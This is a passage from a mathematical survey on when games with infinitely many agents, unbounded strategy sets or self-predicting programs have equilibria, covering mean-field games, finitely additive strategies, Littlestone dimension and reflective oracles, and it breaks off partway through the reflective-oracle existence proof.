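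A single agent with a discontinuous payoff can be enough to rule out an exact equilibrium. In another of Rachmilevitch's games, each agent picks 0 or 1. Each agent after the first earns the number it picks if all the agents before it pick 1, and loses that number otherwise. Agent 1 loses the number it picks if all the others pick 1, and earns it otherwise. If agent 1 picks 1 for certain, so does agent 2, then agent 3 and so on, and agent 1 would do better with 0. If agent 1 picks 0 for certain, so do all the others, and it would do better with 1. Agent 1 would randomise only if the others all picked 1 with probability exactly ½, but that probability is 0 or 1 when the others play their best responses. If the chance that all earlier agents picked 1 ever falls below ½, the next agent picks 0, and if it never does, every agent after the first picks 1 for certain. Rachmilevitch's *A note on discontinuity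 and approximate equilibria in games with infinitely many players* (2020) strengthens this result with a game that lacks even "perfect" ε-equilibria, although one agent's payoff has only a single point of discontinuity.

Voorneveld's game in *The possibility of impossible stairways* (2010) has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below ½, even under the usual definition. Each of infinitely many agents picks 0 or 1 and wants to be in the minority. Let s be the limit superior, as n grows, of the share of 1s among the first n agents. If s is above ½, the agents that picked 0 earn 1, and otherwise the agents that picked 1 do. Everyone else earns 0. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues give a short proof in *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2021). No finite number of agents can affect s, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law the probability that s is above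 ½ is 0 or 1. If it is 0, picking 1 earns 1 for certain, so in an ε-equilibrium every agent picks 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. Since 1 − ε is more than ½, s would then be above ½, a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out probability 1.

Repeating the game forever can restore an equilibrium. Suppose an agent's total payoff is 1 if it wins in all but finitely many rounds, and 0 otherwise. Let agent i pick 0 in the first i rounds and 1 in every later round. In any round only finitely many agents pick 1, so those agents win. Agent i therefore wins every round after round i and gets a total payoff of 1, so no agent can do better.

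Voorneveld found that infinitely many agents with identical payoffs can each play a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, and still all get the lowest possible payoff. For example, suppose agents numbered 1, 2, 3, … each pick 0 or 1. If finitely many pick 1, every agent earns the sum of 1/2ʲ over the agents j that picked 1. Otherwise, every agent earns 0. Picking 1 never lowers this payoff and often raises it. But if all agents pick 1, they all earn 0, whereas they would earn about 0.999 if only the first ten did.

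### What is equivalent to the axiom of choice

Kosowsky proves that a principle for extending existence from finitely many agents to infinitely many is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The principle concerns games with any number of agents that meet three conditions:

- Each agent's strategy set is non-empty and compact, and any two strategies that some open set tells apart have disjoint neighbourhoods.
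- Each agent's set of best replies is non-empty and closed, and it varies continuously with the other agents' strategies, in the sense of upper hemicontinuity.
- Whenever one fixes the strategies of all but finitely many agents, the remaining agents have an equilibrium among themselves.

The principle is that every such game has an equilibrium. An equilibrium here consists of one strategy per agent, without further randomising, though each strategy may itself be mixed.

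The axiom of choice implies the principle by the argument in steps 3 to 5 above. For the converse, any infinite collection of non-empty sets defines a game in which each set has its own agent, who picks a member of it. Each set has the indiscrete topology, whose only open sets are the empty set and the whole set, and every choice is a best reply. If the product of the sets were empty, there would be no way to fix the strategies of all but finitely many agents, because the finitely many remaining picks require no axiom and would complete a point of the product. The condition on finite groups would then hold vacuously, and by the principle the game would have an equilibrium. But an equilibrium is a choice of one member from each set, which contradicts the assumption that the product is empty.

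Kosowsky's *Nash Equilibrium and Axiom of Choice Are Equivalent* derives the axiom of choice from the existence of equilibria, but the proof uses strategy sets that are not Hausdorff. For agents that randomise over finitely many actions, Peleg's theorem needs no more than the Boolean prime ideal theorem, which is also enough to prove that the policy space is compact. If there are only countably many agents and their actions are numbered, neither result needs any form of the axiom of choice.

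### A continuum of agents

In Voorneveld's game, the share of agents that pick 1 depends on the order of the list, so renumbering the agents can change who wins. Schmeidler avoided this in 1973 by replacing the list with a continuum, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, in which each agent has weight zero. The share of agents that pick 1 is then the length of the set of those agents. An agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the population's behaviour, which no single agent can change. In an equilibrium of such a *non-atomic game*, all agents play best replies except possibly a set of weight zero.

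Schmeidler proved that an equilibrium exists if each agent has finitely many actions, a measurability condition holds, and payoffs are continuous in the topology where strategy profiles converge if their averages over every set of agents converge. This is the Young topology with agents in place of observations. The proof uses the Fan–Glicksberg theorem. If each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the share of the population that takes each action, there is also an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

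For example, let m be the share of agents that pick 1. An agent earns 1 − m for picking 1 and m for picking 0. Let φ(m) be the set of shares that can arise when every agent plays a best reply to m. Everyone picks 1 if m is below ½ and 0 if it is above. At ½ every agent is indifferent, so any share can arise. This is the same map that illustrated Kakutani's theorem, and its fixed point is ½. There, half of the agents can pick 1 and the rest 0, so no agent needs to randomise. The set φ(½) is convex because the population can be divided in any proportion.

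To guarantee an equilibrium, payoffs must still be continuous in m. Under Voorneveld's rule, where m is the share of agents who pick 1, everyone wants to pick 1 if m is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher, so no value of m is a fixed point.

These models usually assume that agents observe the population's true behaviour. Khan and colleagues consider this assumption too restrictive now that social media firms' software selects what each person sees, and they have begun to study models without it.

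### Mean-field games with learned summaries

*Mean-field games* describe large populations of similar agents that act over many steps. Each agent has a state, such as its location. Its rewards and next state depend on its state, its action and the distribution of the whole population. An equilibrium is a policy that is a best reply for a single agent when everyone else uses it. To prove that an equilibrium exists, one shows that there is a population distribution that agents reproduce when they respond optimally to it.

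The full distribution can be too large to estimate, so *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the population matters only through a short list of averages. In its routing game, each agent travels from one of 5 origins to one of 5 destinations through two layers of 4 nodes, choosing one node in each layer. There are 400 combinations of trip and route, but travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments. A *feature map* assigns to each combination a list of 56 zeros and ones that marks the segments it uses, and the population summary is the average of these lists. The learner has to learn the feature map from data.

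Makkar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states, actions and steps, the features are bounded, and rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the summary:

1. Consider a path of summaries, one for each step. The possible paths form a compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions. The proof needs the whole path, because two populations can have the same summary now and different ones later.
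2. Hold a path fixed. A single agent then faces an ordinary decision problem. Describe its behaviour by the probability of each state and action at each step. The feasible probabilities satisfy linear equations and the expected reward is linear in them, so the best ones form a convex set. The best policies need not.
3. Calculate the value of each action backwards from the last step. These values are continuous in the path. Behaviour is optimal exactly when it gives no weight to actions with less than the highest value, and this property survives limits. The map from paths to optimal behaviour therefore has a closed graph.
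4. Averaging the features over optimal behaviour gives a new path. Averaging is linear, so the new paths that can arise from a given path also form a convex set. By Kakutani's theorem, some path is among the new paths that arise from it.
5. Divide the probability of each state and action by the probability of the state to get a policy. (In states that agents never reach, the policy can be anything.) Working forwards step by step, one finds that a population using this policy generates exactly the path from step 4. The policy is therefore a best reply to the population that uses it.

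The fixed point is in a finite-dimensional space, so the proof does not need Tychonoff's theorem even though the population is infinite. In the routing game, the space has 56 dimensions.

The same proof applies to a model with learned features, as long as they are bounded and the learned rewards and transitions are continuous. But an equilibrium of the learned game may not be an equilibrium of the real one. To measure the difference in the routing game, Makkar and colleagues fitted several reward models of equal size, computed an approximate equilibrium for each and calculated how much an agent could gain by deviating under the true rewards. With 200,000 logged observations and 1,024 samples of the population for each, an agent could gain less by deviating from the equilibrium computed with the learned summary than from those computed with a model that averaged raw descriptions of the routes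 or one that ignored the population. Models that received the true features did better still. A model that received the frequencies of all 400 combinations did worse on average than the learned summary, although those frequencies contain all the information in the summary.

### Large but finite populations

A mean-field equilibrium is usually only an approximate equilibrium for a finite population. *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games…* (Huang, He and Krause, 2024) cites a result by Yardim and colleagues that if N similar agents all use the mean-field equilibrium policy, none can gain more than a constant times 1/√N by deviating. The distribution of N independent agents typically differs from the infinite-population distribution by about 1/√N. One agent's change of action directly shifts the N-agent distribution by at most about 1/N.

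A simple game shows that the gain can be this large. Each agent tosses a fair coin, then either refuses a bet and earns 0 or accepts it and earns |h − ½|, where h is the share of heads in the population. In an infinite population h is exactly ½, so accepting also earns 0 and "always refuse" is an equilibrium. Accepting earns about 0.04 on average with 100 agents and about 0.004 with 10,000.

The constant in the bound can be large when agents interact over many steps. If the dynamics double any small departure from the expected distribution at each step, the departure grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. Even among a million agents, where it starts at about 0.001, it may then no longer be small. The bound also requires that rewards and transition probabilities change at a limited rate as the distribution changes. Continuity is enough for the existence proof but does not guarantee this.

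Agents can be of different types. Huang and colleagues convert a game with finitely many types of agents into one with a single type and restricted policies. Lambrecht and Laurière (2025), in *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games*, consider finitely many teams, each with infinitely many cooperating agents and a central planner. They treat the distribution of each team's states as part of the state of a game among the planners, and use Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's theorem to prove that this game has an equilibrium. They do not prove that it is an approximate equilibrium when the teams are large but finite.

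A finite population can also have equilibria that the mean-field model lacks. Suppose N patient agents play a prisoner's dilemma in every round and can see everyone's past actions. They can sustain cooperation if each of them defects forever once anyone has defected. In the mean-field model, one agent's defection leaves the population's distribution unchanged, so agents whose policies respond only to that distribution cannot punish it.

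## Existence without a compact strategy space

The largest-integer game has no equilibrium because its set of mixed strategies is not compact. Probability can shift towards ever larger numbers without the strategies approaching a limit. Some theorists have identified the games in which this can happen and proved that the rest have equilibria. Others have added strategies to make the set compact, which gives every game with bounded payoffs an equilibrium, but agents cannot carry out some of the added strategies.

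### Triangular tables

Take a game between two agents in which every outcome is a win for one of them. Write it as a table with a row for each option of agent 1, a column for each option of agent 2, and a 1 wherever agent 1 wins. If agent 1 wins ties in the largest-integer game, the table begins like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
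| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A table is *triangular* if its rows and columns can be ordered to give this pattern. A game has the *minimax property* if it makes no difference which agent commits to a mixed strategy first. Such a game has a value v, and for every positive ε it has an ε-equilibrium in which each agent's strategy guarantees it a payoff at most ε/2 below what it gets at v.

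Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, proved that if a table has finite *VC dimension*, the game and all smaller games formed by deleting options have the minimax property exactly when the table contains no infinite triangle. The VC dimension is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. It is 1 for the largest-integer table, because no row has a 0 in one column and a 1 in a later column.

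The theorem can apply even when the table contains triangles of every finite size. Suppose each agent names a block n and a whole number from 1 to n, and agent 1 wins if the blocks agree and its number is at least as large as agent 2's. The table contains a triangle of size n for every n. It contains no infinite triangle, because every column of an infinite triangle has infinitely many 1s, and a column for block n has at most n. The game has value 0, because for any N agent 2 can choose uniformly among N blocks and keep agent 1's chance of winning to at most 1/N.

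The proof supposes that the order of commitment matters and then finds an infinite triangle:

1. Suppose agent 1 can guarantee a winning chance of at most α, but agent 2 cannot hold it below some β greater than α. Against any finite list of agent 2's options, agent 1 then has a mixed strategy that wins with probability at least β. Against any finite list of agent 1's options, agent 2 has one that holds agent 1 to α or less.
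2. Let the agents take turns to add a mixed strategy to a list, each chosen to do well against every option that the opponent's earlier strategies use. Because the VC dimension is finite, each strategy can be an equal-weight average of at most m options, for some fixed m, with only a small loss.
3. Any two strategies on the list, one from each agent, define a table of at most m by m entries. There are finitely many such tables. Ramsey's theorem, on colouring the pairs from an infinite set with finitely many colours, then gives an infinite part of the list in which the table depends only on which agent's strategy came earlier.
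4. Agent 1 does better when its strategy is the later one. So some entry of the table is 1 when agent 1's strategy is later and 0 when it is earlier. The options at that entry form an infinite triangle.

Step 2 needs the bound on the VC dimension, but Holzman later proved the result without it. His theorem covers, for example, a game in which agent 2 names a block n and a number from 1 to n, and agent 1 names a block m and a set of numbers from 1 to m. Agent 1 wins if m = n and the set contains agent 2's number. Every pattern of 0s and 1s appears on the n columns of block n, so the VC dimension is infinite, but each column has finitely many 1s.

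Holzman's proof uses the fact that the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s is compact, which follows from Tychonoff's theorem. Each row is such a sequence. If agent 2 may use only its first n options, the game is in effect finite and has a value vₙ, and these values fall to a limit v as n grows. Agent 1's best strategies in these games have a subsequence that converges to a distribution over rows and limits of rows, and this distribution gives a winning probability of at least v against every column.

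However, agent 1 may not be able to play the limit rows. In the largest-integer game, the rows converge to a row of 1s, which corresponds to the unavailable option "infinity". Every vₙ is 1, yet agent 1 cannot guarantee itself more than 0. Holzman shows that without an infinite triangle, for any limit row, some mixture of finitely many actual rows wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every column where the limit row has a 1. Agent 1 can therefore replace the limit rows with such mixtures and secure (1 − ε)v.

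The theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. In an example from Hanneke and colleagues, Alice and Bob each name a whole number, and Bob wins if the numbers match. Alice wins with probability at least 1 − 1/N if she picks uniformly from the first N numbers. But any distribution she uses gives some number a positive probability, and Bob can name that number. She therefore cannot guarantee a win, and the game has no exact equilibrium.

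Holzman also reports that Hanneke extended the result to payoffs that can take any value in a bounded range. The forbidden pattern is then an infinite table in which every entry on one side of the diagonal exceeds every entry on the other side by at least some fixed amount.

### Classifiers and the Littlestone dimension

Hanneke and colleagues needed the theorem for a game from machine learning. A learner picks a classifier from some class, where a classifier is a rule that labels every possible input as positive or negative. An adversary picks an input and a label, and the learner wins if its classifier gives the input that label.

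The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of classifiers is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class fits them all. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 and each classifier labels as positive all inputs from some threshold upwards, with 1,024 possible thresholds. The adversary can ask about the middle input, declare the learner's answer wrong, and repeat with the half of the thresholds that remain. This forces ten mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is 10. If every whole number can be a threshold, the dimension is infinite.

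By a 1978 result of Shelah's, a class has finite Littlestone dimension exactly when its triangular sub-tables have bounded size. When their size is bounded, the game between learner and adversary has the minimax property. Hanneke and colleagues use this to build a learner that makes at most a constant times the optimal number of mistakes and predicts by majority vote among a limited number of classifiers from the class.

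Otherwise a game may have no value, as thresholds on the entire number line show. If the learner commits first to a distribution over thresholds, the adversary can choose an input so low that almost no threshold lies below it, and label it positive. The learner therefore cannot guarantee any accuracy above zero. If the adversary commits first, the learner can be right nearly half the time or better, with a threshold so low that it labels almost every input positive or so high that it labels almost every input negative. The gap closes if the class also contains "always positive" and "always negative", because the learner can then choose between them by a coin toss and be right half the time on average, whatever the adversary does. The payoff table still contains an infinite triangle, so a game can have a value even though some smaller game inside it has none.

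In *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning*, Daskalakis and Golowich (2022) bound the regret of learning agents in games with more than two agents. An agent's *regret* is the extra amount that its best single option would have earned over all rounds. Each of K agents receives 0 or 1 in every round, and each agent's payoff table has Littlestone dimension at most d. If all agents use the paper's learning rule for T rounds, each has a regret of at most about d^(3/4)·√K·T^(1/4), up to logarithms. With sixteen times as many rounds, the bound per round falls to an eighth.

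When two agents with opposed interests both have low regret, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. With other payoffs or more agents, low regret guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution of options, possibly correlated, from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a single option. Daskalakis and Golowich leave open whether their result extends to tables with infinite Littlestone dimension but no infinite triangle.

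### A learning guarantee that fails for infinite classes

A learner can face the largest-integer game even when the Littlestone dimension is 1. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly proposes a classifier from a class. Whenever the proposal is wrong, the environment returns an input that the proposed and target classifiers label differently. The paper compares this with releasing a language model, collecting responses that users flag as bad, and updating the model.

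Learning may be very slow if the environment can choose the least helpful counterexample. Suppose each classifier labels one of n inputs as positive. The environment can always return the input that the proposed classifier labels positive, which rules out only that classifier. The learner may then need n − 1 proposals. Braverman and colleagues therefore consider *symmetric* environments, where the choice of counterexample would be the same if the learner's classifier and the target were swapped. Using the minimax theorem, they prove that for a finite class with Littlestone dimension d, some learner needs on average at most a constant times d proposals, however large the class is.

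A further example shows that the class must be finite. Let each classifier label exactly one whole number as positive, so that the Littlestone dimension is 1. If the learner proposes the classifier for n and the target is the classifier for m, the two disagree only at n and m. Suppose the environment picks between these inputs with probabilities proportional to 2⁻ⁿ and 2⁻ᵐ. It then returns m, which reveals the target, with probability 1/(1 + 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ). This probability is at least ⅔ if n > m and at most ⅓ if n < m.

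If no target is above a million, the learner can keep proposing 1,000,000 until the environment reveals the target. This takes at most 2.5 proposals on average, including the final correct one, and the same bound holds for any other upper limit. With no limit, for any learner, some targets are so far above its early proposals that the environment will almost certainly keep returning the learner's own numbers, so no bound on the average number of proposals holds for all targets.

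The probabilities of revealing the target form the pattern that Hanneke's extension excludes, with entries of at least ⅔ on one side of the diagonal and at most ⅓ on the other. The learner and whoever picks the target in effect compete to name the larger number. The table of classifiers against labelled inputs contains no infinite triangle, so the obstacle comes from how the environment chooses counterexamples.

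### Finitely additive probabilities

The other approach keeps the game and adds strategies. A *finitely additive probability* p gives every subset of the options a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the whole set, and p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B) whenever A and B have no option in common. The same rule then holds for any finite number of sets with no options in common, but it need not hold for infinitely many. So a finitely additive probability on the whole numbers can give 0 to each number and 1 to the set of all of them.

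Such probabilities always form a compact set. Khan and colleagues prove this in a few lines:

1. A finitely additive probability is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each subset of the options. It is therefore a point in a product of intervals, which is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.
2. Each condition on the list, such as p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B), involves only finitely many of its entries. The condition therefore still holds in the limit when the entries converge one by one.
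3. The lists that meet all the conditions thus form a closed subset of a compact space, which is compact.

Ordinary probability distributions fail at step 2 because the rule that p(1) + p(2) + … equals the probability of the whole set involves infinitely many entries, and a limit can break it. For example, the strategies that play 1 with certainty, 2 with certainty, 3 with certainty and so on all satisfy the rule, but any limit of them gives probability 0 to each number and 1 to the whole set.

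These strategies have limits, but only along subnets. No subsequence converges, because the probability of the set containing every second number named in it alternates between 1 and 0, as with the digit policies. The limits are also impossible to describe explicitly. Without some form of the axiom of choice, standard set theory cannot prove that there is a finitely additive probability on all sets of whole numbers that gives 0 to each number.

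When finitely additive probabilities converge in this sense, the average of every bounded payoff converges too. Rounding the payoff to the nearest hundredth leaves finitely many values, so the average of the rounded payoff is a finite sum of values times probabilities, and this sum converges. Rounding changes the average by at most 0.005, and finer rounding makes the error as small as one likes. Expected payoffs are therefore continuous in the joint distribution of all agents' options, even when the payoffs themselves are discontinuous. Requiring the probability of every subset to converge would normally make the strategy space non-compact, but the added strategies restore compactness.

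### Equilibria for every bounded game

Khan and colleagues use this compactness to prove three theorems about games with any set of agents, any non-empty sets of options and bounded payoffs. They assume no topology on the options and no continuity.

*Theorem A*: every such game has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies.

For finitely many agents, the proof uses Nash's theorem and compactness:

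1. Pick a finite set of options for each agent. By Nash's theorem, the game restricted to these options has an equilibrium.
2. For each such choice F and each positive ε, let E(F, ε) be the set of all ε-equilibria of finite games whose options include those in F, together with the limits of these ε-equilibria.
3. Any finitely many of these sets have a point in common. Combine the options in all the F's into one finite game. Its equilibrium belongs to every one of the sets.
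4. By compactness, all the sets E(F, ε) then have a common point μ, which is a joint distribution of the agents' options.
5. Take any option b of any agent. Since μ belongs to E(F, ε) for every F that contains b and every ε, the agent cannot gain more than ε by switching to b, for any ε. So it cannot gain at all.

The agents still randomise independently: the probability that agent 1 chooses from a set B₁ and agent 2 from a set B₂ is the product of the two separate probabilities. This holds in each finite game and also in the limit. The proof requires best replies to form convex sets only in the finite games, and it needs no fixed-point theorem in infinite dimensions. For infinitely many agents, Khan and colleagues also restrict play to finitely many agents at a time.

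By Theorem B, the set of equilibria is compact, and when the payoffs of games converge uniformly, any limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game.

A game with ordinary ε-equilibria for every positive ε therefore also has an exact equilibrium that is a limit of them. In the game where Bob tries to match Alice's number, Alice's uniform distributions over the first N numbers have a finitely additive limit that gives every number probability 0, so Bob wins with probability 0 whichever single number he names. In the game with two shops on a street, the first shop's strategy gives probability 1 to every interval that runs up to 0.8 without including it, and probability 0 to the point 0.8 itself.

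By *Theorem C*, there is always an equilibrium that is a limit of equilibria of finite games, where the finite games eventually include any given option. Every such equilibrium has the stability described in Theorem B. Both results still hold if one first repeatedly deletes weakly dominated options from each finite game. (A *weakly dominated* option never earns more than some alternative and sometimes earns less.) Khan and colleagues add that the resulting equilibria give probability 0 to the set of all options that repeated deletion would remove from the original game.

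The new strategies can raise the agents' payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, two agents always receive the same payoff. Agent 1 picks a number x from 0 to 1 and one of two modes, and agent 2 picks a number y from 0 to 1. In the first mode, each receives (2 − x)(2 − y). In the second, each receives 1.5(1 + x)(1 + y) if both numbers are below 1, and 0 otherwise. The only ordinary equilibrium uses the first mode with x = y = 0 and gives each agent 4. A finitely additive equilibrium uses the second mode with both numbers "just below 1" and gives each agent 6. If both agents pick 0.99 in the second mode, each receives about 5.94, and neither could gain more than 0.03 by changing only their own choice.

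If strategy sets are compact Hausdorff and payoffs are continuous, each finitely additive equilibrium has the same payoffs as some ordinary, countably additive equilibrium. For discounted agents with finitely many actions and observations, finitely additive equilibria therefore give the same payoffs as the ordinary equilibria covered by Glicksberg's theorem.

For agents that act more than once, the equilibria may depend on how one sets up the finite games. Suppose agent 1 chooses a number, and agent 2 sees it and responds. One can replace the set of numbers with finite sets at each step, or treat agent 2's complete plans as its options and take finite sets of plans. Khan and colleagues cite an example by Stinchcombe in which these two methods produce substantially different games.

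### Drawing an option and averaging payoffs

No agent can choose an option by sampling from a probability distribution that gives 0 to each whole number and 1 to all of them together. If a program tosses coins to decide which whole number to print, the probability that it prints a number at all is the sum of the probabilities of printing each one. If those are all 0, the program has probability 0 of printing a number.

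Agents can't carry out finitely additive strategies, but this matters little when a game has ordinary ε-equilibria. A shop that cannot locate "just left of 0.8" can locate at 0.799 and lose almost nothing. But the largest-integer game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, so no strategy that an agent could carry out approximates its finitely additive equilibria.

The payoffs in that game are also ambiguous, because they depend on the order of averaging. Suppose both agents use probabilities that give 0 to every single number. If we fix agent 1's number at 1,000, agent 2's number is larger with probability 1, so agent 1 earns −1. The same is true of any other number agent 1 might name, so its average payoff seems to be −1. But if we fix agent 2's number first, agent 1's is larger with probability 1, and agent 1's average payoff seems to be 1. With ordinary probabilities, Fubini's theorem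 guarantees that the order of averaging doesn't matter for bounded payoffs.

The two agents' separate strategies do not determine the probability that agent 1's number is larger. Independence fixes the probability of events such as "agent 1's number is even and agent 2's is above 50", but "agent 1's number is larger" is not a finite combination of such events, and its probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues therefore make the joint distribution part of the equilibrium. In the largest-integer game, every such joint distribution is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to a single number earns −1. Agent 1's equilibrium payoff can be any number from −1 to 1.

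For games with outcomes 0 and 1, the order of averaging can matter only if the table contains an infinite triangle. This follows from a criterion of Pták's that Simons applied to finitely additive probabilities in 1968. If the two orders disagree, there are infinite lists of rows and columns in which every row has the same outcome, say 1, in all late columns, and every column has the outcome 0 in all late rows. These lists contain a triangle.

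In 1950 Karlin mistakenly claimed that every zero-sum game on the square with bounded, measurable payoffs has a finitely additive equilibrium. Yanovskaya noticed in 1970 that he had in effect changed the order of averaging. Khan and colleagues construct a counterexample in which each agent averages over the other's choice first and plays a best reply. Both then appear to earn −1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

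Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017, 2021) avoid the ambiguity by changing the definition of equilibrium. They assign an agent the highest payoff consistent with the strategies in equilibrium, and the lowest when it deviates. In the largest-integer game, both agents then get a payoff of 1. Khan and colleagues object that such payoffs can be impossible to achieve. For example, when two firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheaper one, the definition allows both firms to earn the full monopoly profit, as if each had undercut the other.

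In Milchtaich's *best-response equilibrium* (2023), for every positive ε, each agent's strategy gives probability 0 to the options whose average payoff against the others' strategies is more than ε below the best. In the largest-integer game, every number has an average payoff of −1 by this calculation, but Milchtaich warns against concluding that both agents receive −1. The definition identifies strategies that the agents have no reason to change, but does not always determine their payoffs. Khan and colleagues criticise it for this, and because it too allows unreasonable results in price competition.

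Their definition is also limited, because it considers only deviations to a single option. In the equilibrium where agent 1 earns −1, it would not gain by switching to any whole number, but it would earn 1 under another joint distribution with the same separate strategies. Khan and colleagues reply that a deviation to a finitely additive strategy has no definite payoff until one specifies the limit that leads to it.

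That reply is part of a broader defence of finitely additive strategies, which is that the equilibria of Theorem C are limits of equilibria of ordinary finite games. Khan and colleagues say that critics would need "a principled repudiation of the validity of finite approximations to games". In finite versions of the largest-integer game, each agent names the largest number available to it, so agent 1's payoff in the limit can only be −1, 0 or 1. The finite versions describe real machines reasonably well, since any machine has a largest number it can write down, and the one with more memory wins. But the infinite game does not specify which machine has more memory, and the payoffs depend on that.

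### Whitmeyer's game

Whitmeyer's *TANSTAAFE* (2026), short for "There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium", shows that a theory that gives every game an equilibrium must give up something else. An option is *strictly dominated* if some other option, or a lottery over finitely many options, earns more whatever the opponents do. One would expect agents to avoid such options, and in a finite game no equilibrium uses them.

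In Whitmeyer's game, each of two agents picks heads, tails or a whole number. If both pick a side of the coin, they play matching pennies for a stake of 1. Otherwise heads and tails score 0, the number n scores n/(2(n + 1)), and the agent with the higher score wins the difference from the other. The scores for 1, 2, 3, … are ¼, ⅓, ⅜, …, rising towards ½, so each number is strictly dominated by the next. Heads and tails are not dominated, since each earns the highest possible payoff of 1 against one of the opponent's choices.

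Suppose that some theory of equilibrium ignores the whole set of dominated options, here all the numbers:

1. When agent 1 considers the option 1, it then treats agent 2 as certain to pick heads or tails. Against either, the option 1 earns ¼.
2. For the same reason, agent 2 expects ¼ from the option 1.
3. In an equilibrium no agent can gain by deviating, so each must already earn at least ¼. But the payoffs sum to zero.

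So no theory can provide an equilibrium for every bounded game, satisfy this minimal requirement for zero-sum games, and always ignore the whole set of dominated options. The argument does not assume that agents use probabilities to evaluate their options, so it also covers more general ways of assessing what an opponent will do.

Whitmeyer proves that a weaker standard can always be met with finitely many agents, since every bounded game has a finitely additive equilibrium in which each strictly dominated option, taken by itself, has probability 0. Limits of equilibria of finite games have this property because, once a finite game includes both a dominated option and the lottery that beats it, its equilibria never use that option. The limit therefore gives the option probability 0.

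Whitmeyer's own game shows how little this can mean. If each agent has only finitely many numbers available, the only equilibrium is for both to name their largest number. In the limit each number has probability 0, but the set of all numbers has probability 1, so the agents play dominated options with probability 1. This contradicts the last part of Theorem C, that equilibria obtained by repeated deletion give probability 0 to the whole set of deleted options, but it doesn't affect the proof that such equilibria exist.

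An approximate equilibrium can use only dominated options even without finitely additive probabilities. If both agents name 49 in Whitmeyer's game, neither can gain as much as 0.01 by deviating, so this is an ordinary approximate equilibrium. The option 49 is dominated, although an agent would gain almost nothing by avoiding dominated options.

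## Agents that predict one another: reflective oracles

An agent must predict what the other agents will do to play a best reply. If they are trying to predict it at the same time, ordinary computation fails. One remedy is to let all the agents consult a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical random device whose answers are a fixed point of the kind that Kakutani's theorem supplies. The proof that such a device exists uses Tychonoff's theorem. Agents that share an oracle play Nash equilibria, but no program can compute the oracle's answers to a guaranteed accuracy.

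### Why simulation fails

Suppose that Even and Odd, the players in matching pennies, are computer programs with unlimited running time, and that each has the other's source code. Even could run Odd's program and match its choice. But if Odd's program starts by running Even's, neither run ever ends. A cleverer method of prediction would not help. If both programs are deterministic and both predict correctly, Even's coin must both match Odd's and differ from it, which is impossible.

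Computer scientists often study such limits by adding an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle reports whether a given ordinary program eventually stops. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but in general cannot predict other programs that use the same oracle.

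### The definition and the self-negating program

Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can toss coins with any rational probability and can consult an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle is *reflective* if

- it answers 1 whenever M outputs 1 with probability above p, and
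- it answers 0 whenever M outputs 1 with probability below p.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. The program M may consult O, even about M itself. The oracle answers repeated queries independently. A program can find another program's output probability to within a millionth in twenty queries by halving the interval of possible values each time.

Let M consult the oracle about (M, ½) and output the opposite of the answer. M can refer to itself in this way because, as Kleene proved, a program can obtain its own source code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

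1. If x is below ½, M outputs 1 with probability above ½. The oracle must then answer 1 for certain, so x = 1, a contradiction.
2. If x is above ½, M outputs 1 with probability below ½. The oracle must then answer 0 for certain, so x = 0, again a contradiction.
3. If x = ½, M outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. The oracle may then answer as it likes, and ½ is consistent.

If M consults the oracle about (M, 0.3) instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − x = 0.3, so x = 0.7. For ½, the map from x to the permitted answers is the one that illustrated Kakutani's theorem. It has a fixed point only because the oracle can randomise.

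Some programs allow several consistent answers. If M outputs the oracle's answer to (M, ½) unchanged, the probability that M outputs 1 can be 0, ½ or 1, so there is more than one reflective oracle.

### The existence proof

Fallenstein and colleagues describe an oracle by two functions, where query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p) and eval(M) stands for the probability that M outputs 1. They count a program together with its current memory contents as a program, so one step of M leads to another program N.

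1. Each pair of functions is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per query and one per program. The set of all pairs is a product of intervals, which is convex and, by Tychonoff's theorem, compact. Since there are only countably many programs and rational numbers, the diagonal argument also proves this.
2. Define a map f that takes a pair (query, eval) to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that meet the following conditions. The number query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The value of eval′(M) depends on the first step of M:
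   - If M halts with output 1 or 0, eval′(M) is that output. If it halts with any other output, eval′(M) can be anything.
   - If M takes an ordinary step to N, eval′(M) = eval(N).
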